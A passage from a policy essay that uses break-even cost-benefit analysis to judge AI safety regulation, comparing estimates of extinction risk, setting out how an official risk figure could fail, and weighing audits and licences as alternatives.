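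Take a rule that costs $10 billion a year and protects 340 million Americans, with a VSL of $10 million. The yearly risk of extinction must fall by

$$\Delta p = \frac{\$10\text{ billion}}{340\text{ million}\times\$10\text{ million}} \approx 0.0000029$$

or about three in a million. If everyone in the world counts at the same value, the rule pays at about one in 8 million. The costs should include any benefits of AI that the rule delays. If slower medical research led to 1,000 more American deaths a year, the cost would double to $20 billion and the required cut would rise to about six in a million.

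People can use this result without agreeing on the total risk. The table shows how much of the risk the $10 billion rule would have to remove under different estimates of the total. Estimates from earlier forecasts are spread evenly over the years they cover.

| Yearly extinction risk from AI | Roughly whose estimate | Share the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | 0.03% |
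| 1 in 2,500 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.7% |
| 1 in 20,000 | Superforecasters in the tournament | 6% |
| 1 in 340,000 | The lowest risk at which the rule can pay | 100% |
| 1 in a million | A firm sceptic | More than all of it |

Hubinger's and the superforecasters' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 200, but both should support the rule if it removes at least 6 per cent of the risk. They can then set aside the size of the risk and collect evidence on how much of it the rule would remove. If the rule requires audits before release, for example, researchers could plant faults in models and count how many the auditors find. If auditors find 60 per cent of the planted faults, the audits cover half of all dangerous projects, and half of the dangerous faults are of a kind that the audits look for, the rule could remove up to 15 per cent of the risk, or less if developers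 failed to fix the faults.

The size of the risk still matters at the bottom of the table. A rule cannot remove more risk than exists, so on these numbers, someone who puts the risk below 1 in 340,000 a year can reject the rule without considering how well it works.

OMB shows how to present a case with two unknowns, using a pollution rule whose known benefits fall $10 million a year short of its costs. The rule might also prevent some of the 200,000 days a year that people miss from work or school, but how many it would prevent and what each is worth are unknown. It breaks even if it prevents all of those missed days at a value of $50 each, half at $100, or a tenth at $500. An agency could publish a similar grid for AI, with the yearly risk on one side and the share of it removed on the other, so that readers can see where their own estimates fall.

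The method is most persuasive when there is a record to compare the threshold with. Shulman and Thornley put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion and assume about one such pandemic a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, and experts in vaccines and disease surveillance can judge whether a one-fifth cut is realistic. For their wider $400 billion programme, which also covers nuclear war and AI, they ask readers to imagine every version of the world that fits present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. At their cautious values, the programme would break even at about 0.6 in 1,000, but there is no record to check either number against.

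A required cut of about three in a million also sounds so small that almost any safety rule seems to achieve it. Agencies should therefore add up the risk reductions they claim for different rules. Ten such rules would together have to remove 29 in a million, more than half of the yearly risk that the superforecasters' estimate implies.

A rule might also increase the risk, for instance by moving AI development to countries with weaker safeguards. If a rule has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the yearly risk by ten in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected cut is only two in a million, and the rule fails. An agency that reported only the required cut would hide this possibility.

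### How an official figure could go wrong

False precision is the easiest failure to spot, because a single figure with four digits would be a sign of it. If a training run adds 38 in a million to the risk, at $3.4 billion for each one in a million, the damage is $129.2 billion. But the surveys and forecasts behind such estimates differ by a factor of 26, so the same run might be priced at $3.4 trillion. OMB tells agencies that an estimate usually cannot be more precise than its most uncertain part. An honest publication would therefore give a range from about $100 billion to $3 trillion.

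Officials may also choose inputs to get the result they want, and the carbon figure was open to this. One sign is a series of changes to the discount rate, the panel and the people counted that all favour a policy the government had already announced. An agency could make this harder by fixing its method before it sees the results and publishing the effect of each change separately. It could also report what OMB calls "switch points", the values of an input at which a rule stops being worthwhile.

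Developers could capture the process because they hold much of the evidence, including test results and records of incidents and internal use, and employ many of the people who can interpret it. They might play down the risk to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to justify requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. Signs of capture would include a hazard estimate based only on tests that developers chose to share, or a panel result that changes sharply when industry employees are left out. The agency should have a legal right to see developers' data, and should publish the panel's result with and without industry employees.

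Of the ways an official figure could fail, reversal by the next government has the clearest precedent. In a comment on the draft of the 2023 Circular, the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center (2023) warned that guidance which seemed to favour one administration's policies might not last. Trump ordered the Circular withdrawn less than 15 months after it was published. The 2003 version had lasted two decades under presidents of both parties, and the 1993 order that requires agencies to weigh costs and benefits is still in force. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the 2023 version was biased, since a new government may also discard sound guidance because it dislikes the results. A figure is more likely to survive if both parties help choose the method and decisions don't depend on its most disputed inputs.

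### Thresholds, audits and licences instead of a figure

The case against an official figure is that governments can regulate dangerous AI without one. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. China requires providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment, which works somewhat like a licence. None of these laws requires a regulator to put a money value on extinction.

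Such rules rely on things officials can observe, such as the computing power used in training, test results or a missing report. They also suit a danger that may increase suddenly. Aviation regulators have long required that any failure that would destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which they usually take to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate that probability from records of how parts fail. An AI licensing office could set a similar requirement, but it would lack comparable records, so for now it would have to rely on specified tests and safeguards.

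Rules that don't price risk also have drawbacks. Thresholds for computing power go out of date as algorithms improve, audits can miss faults that nobody thought to look for, and licences can protect established companies from competition. Penalties may also be too small. California's law sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If each one-in-a-million risk of extinction is priced at $3.4 billion, that fine would cover the expected harm from an added risk of only about three in 10 billion. The law therefore has to work mainly through disclosure and the attention it brings.

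A US agency that wanted to require audits or licences would still have to show that the benefits justified the costs, unless its statute provided otherwise. It could do this with break-even analysis, without an official price per unit of AI. Compulsory audits would also begin to supply data for the hazard module if the agency received the results.
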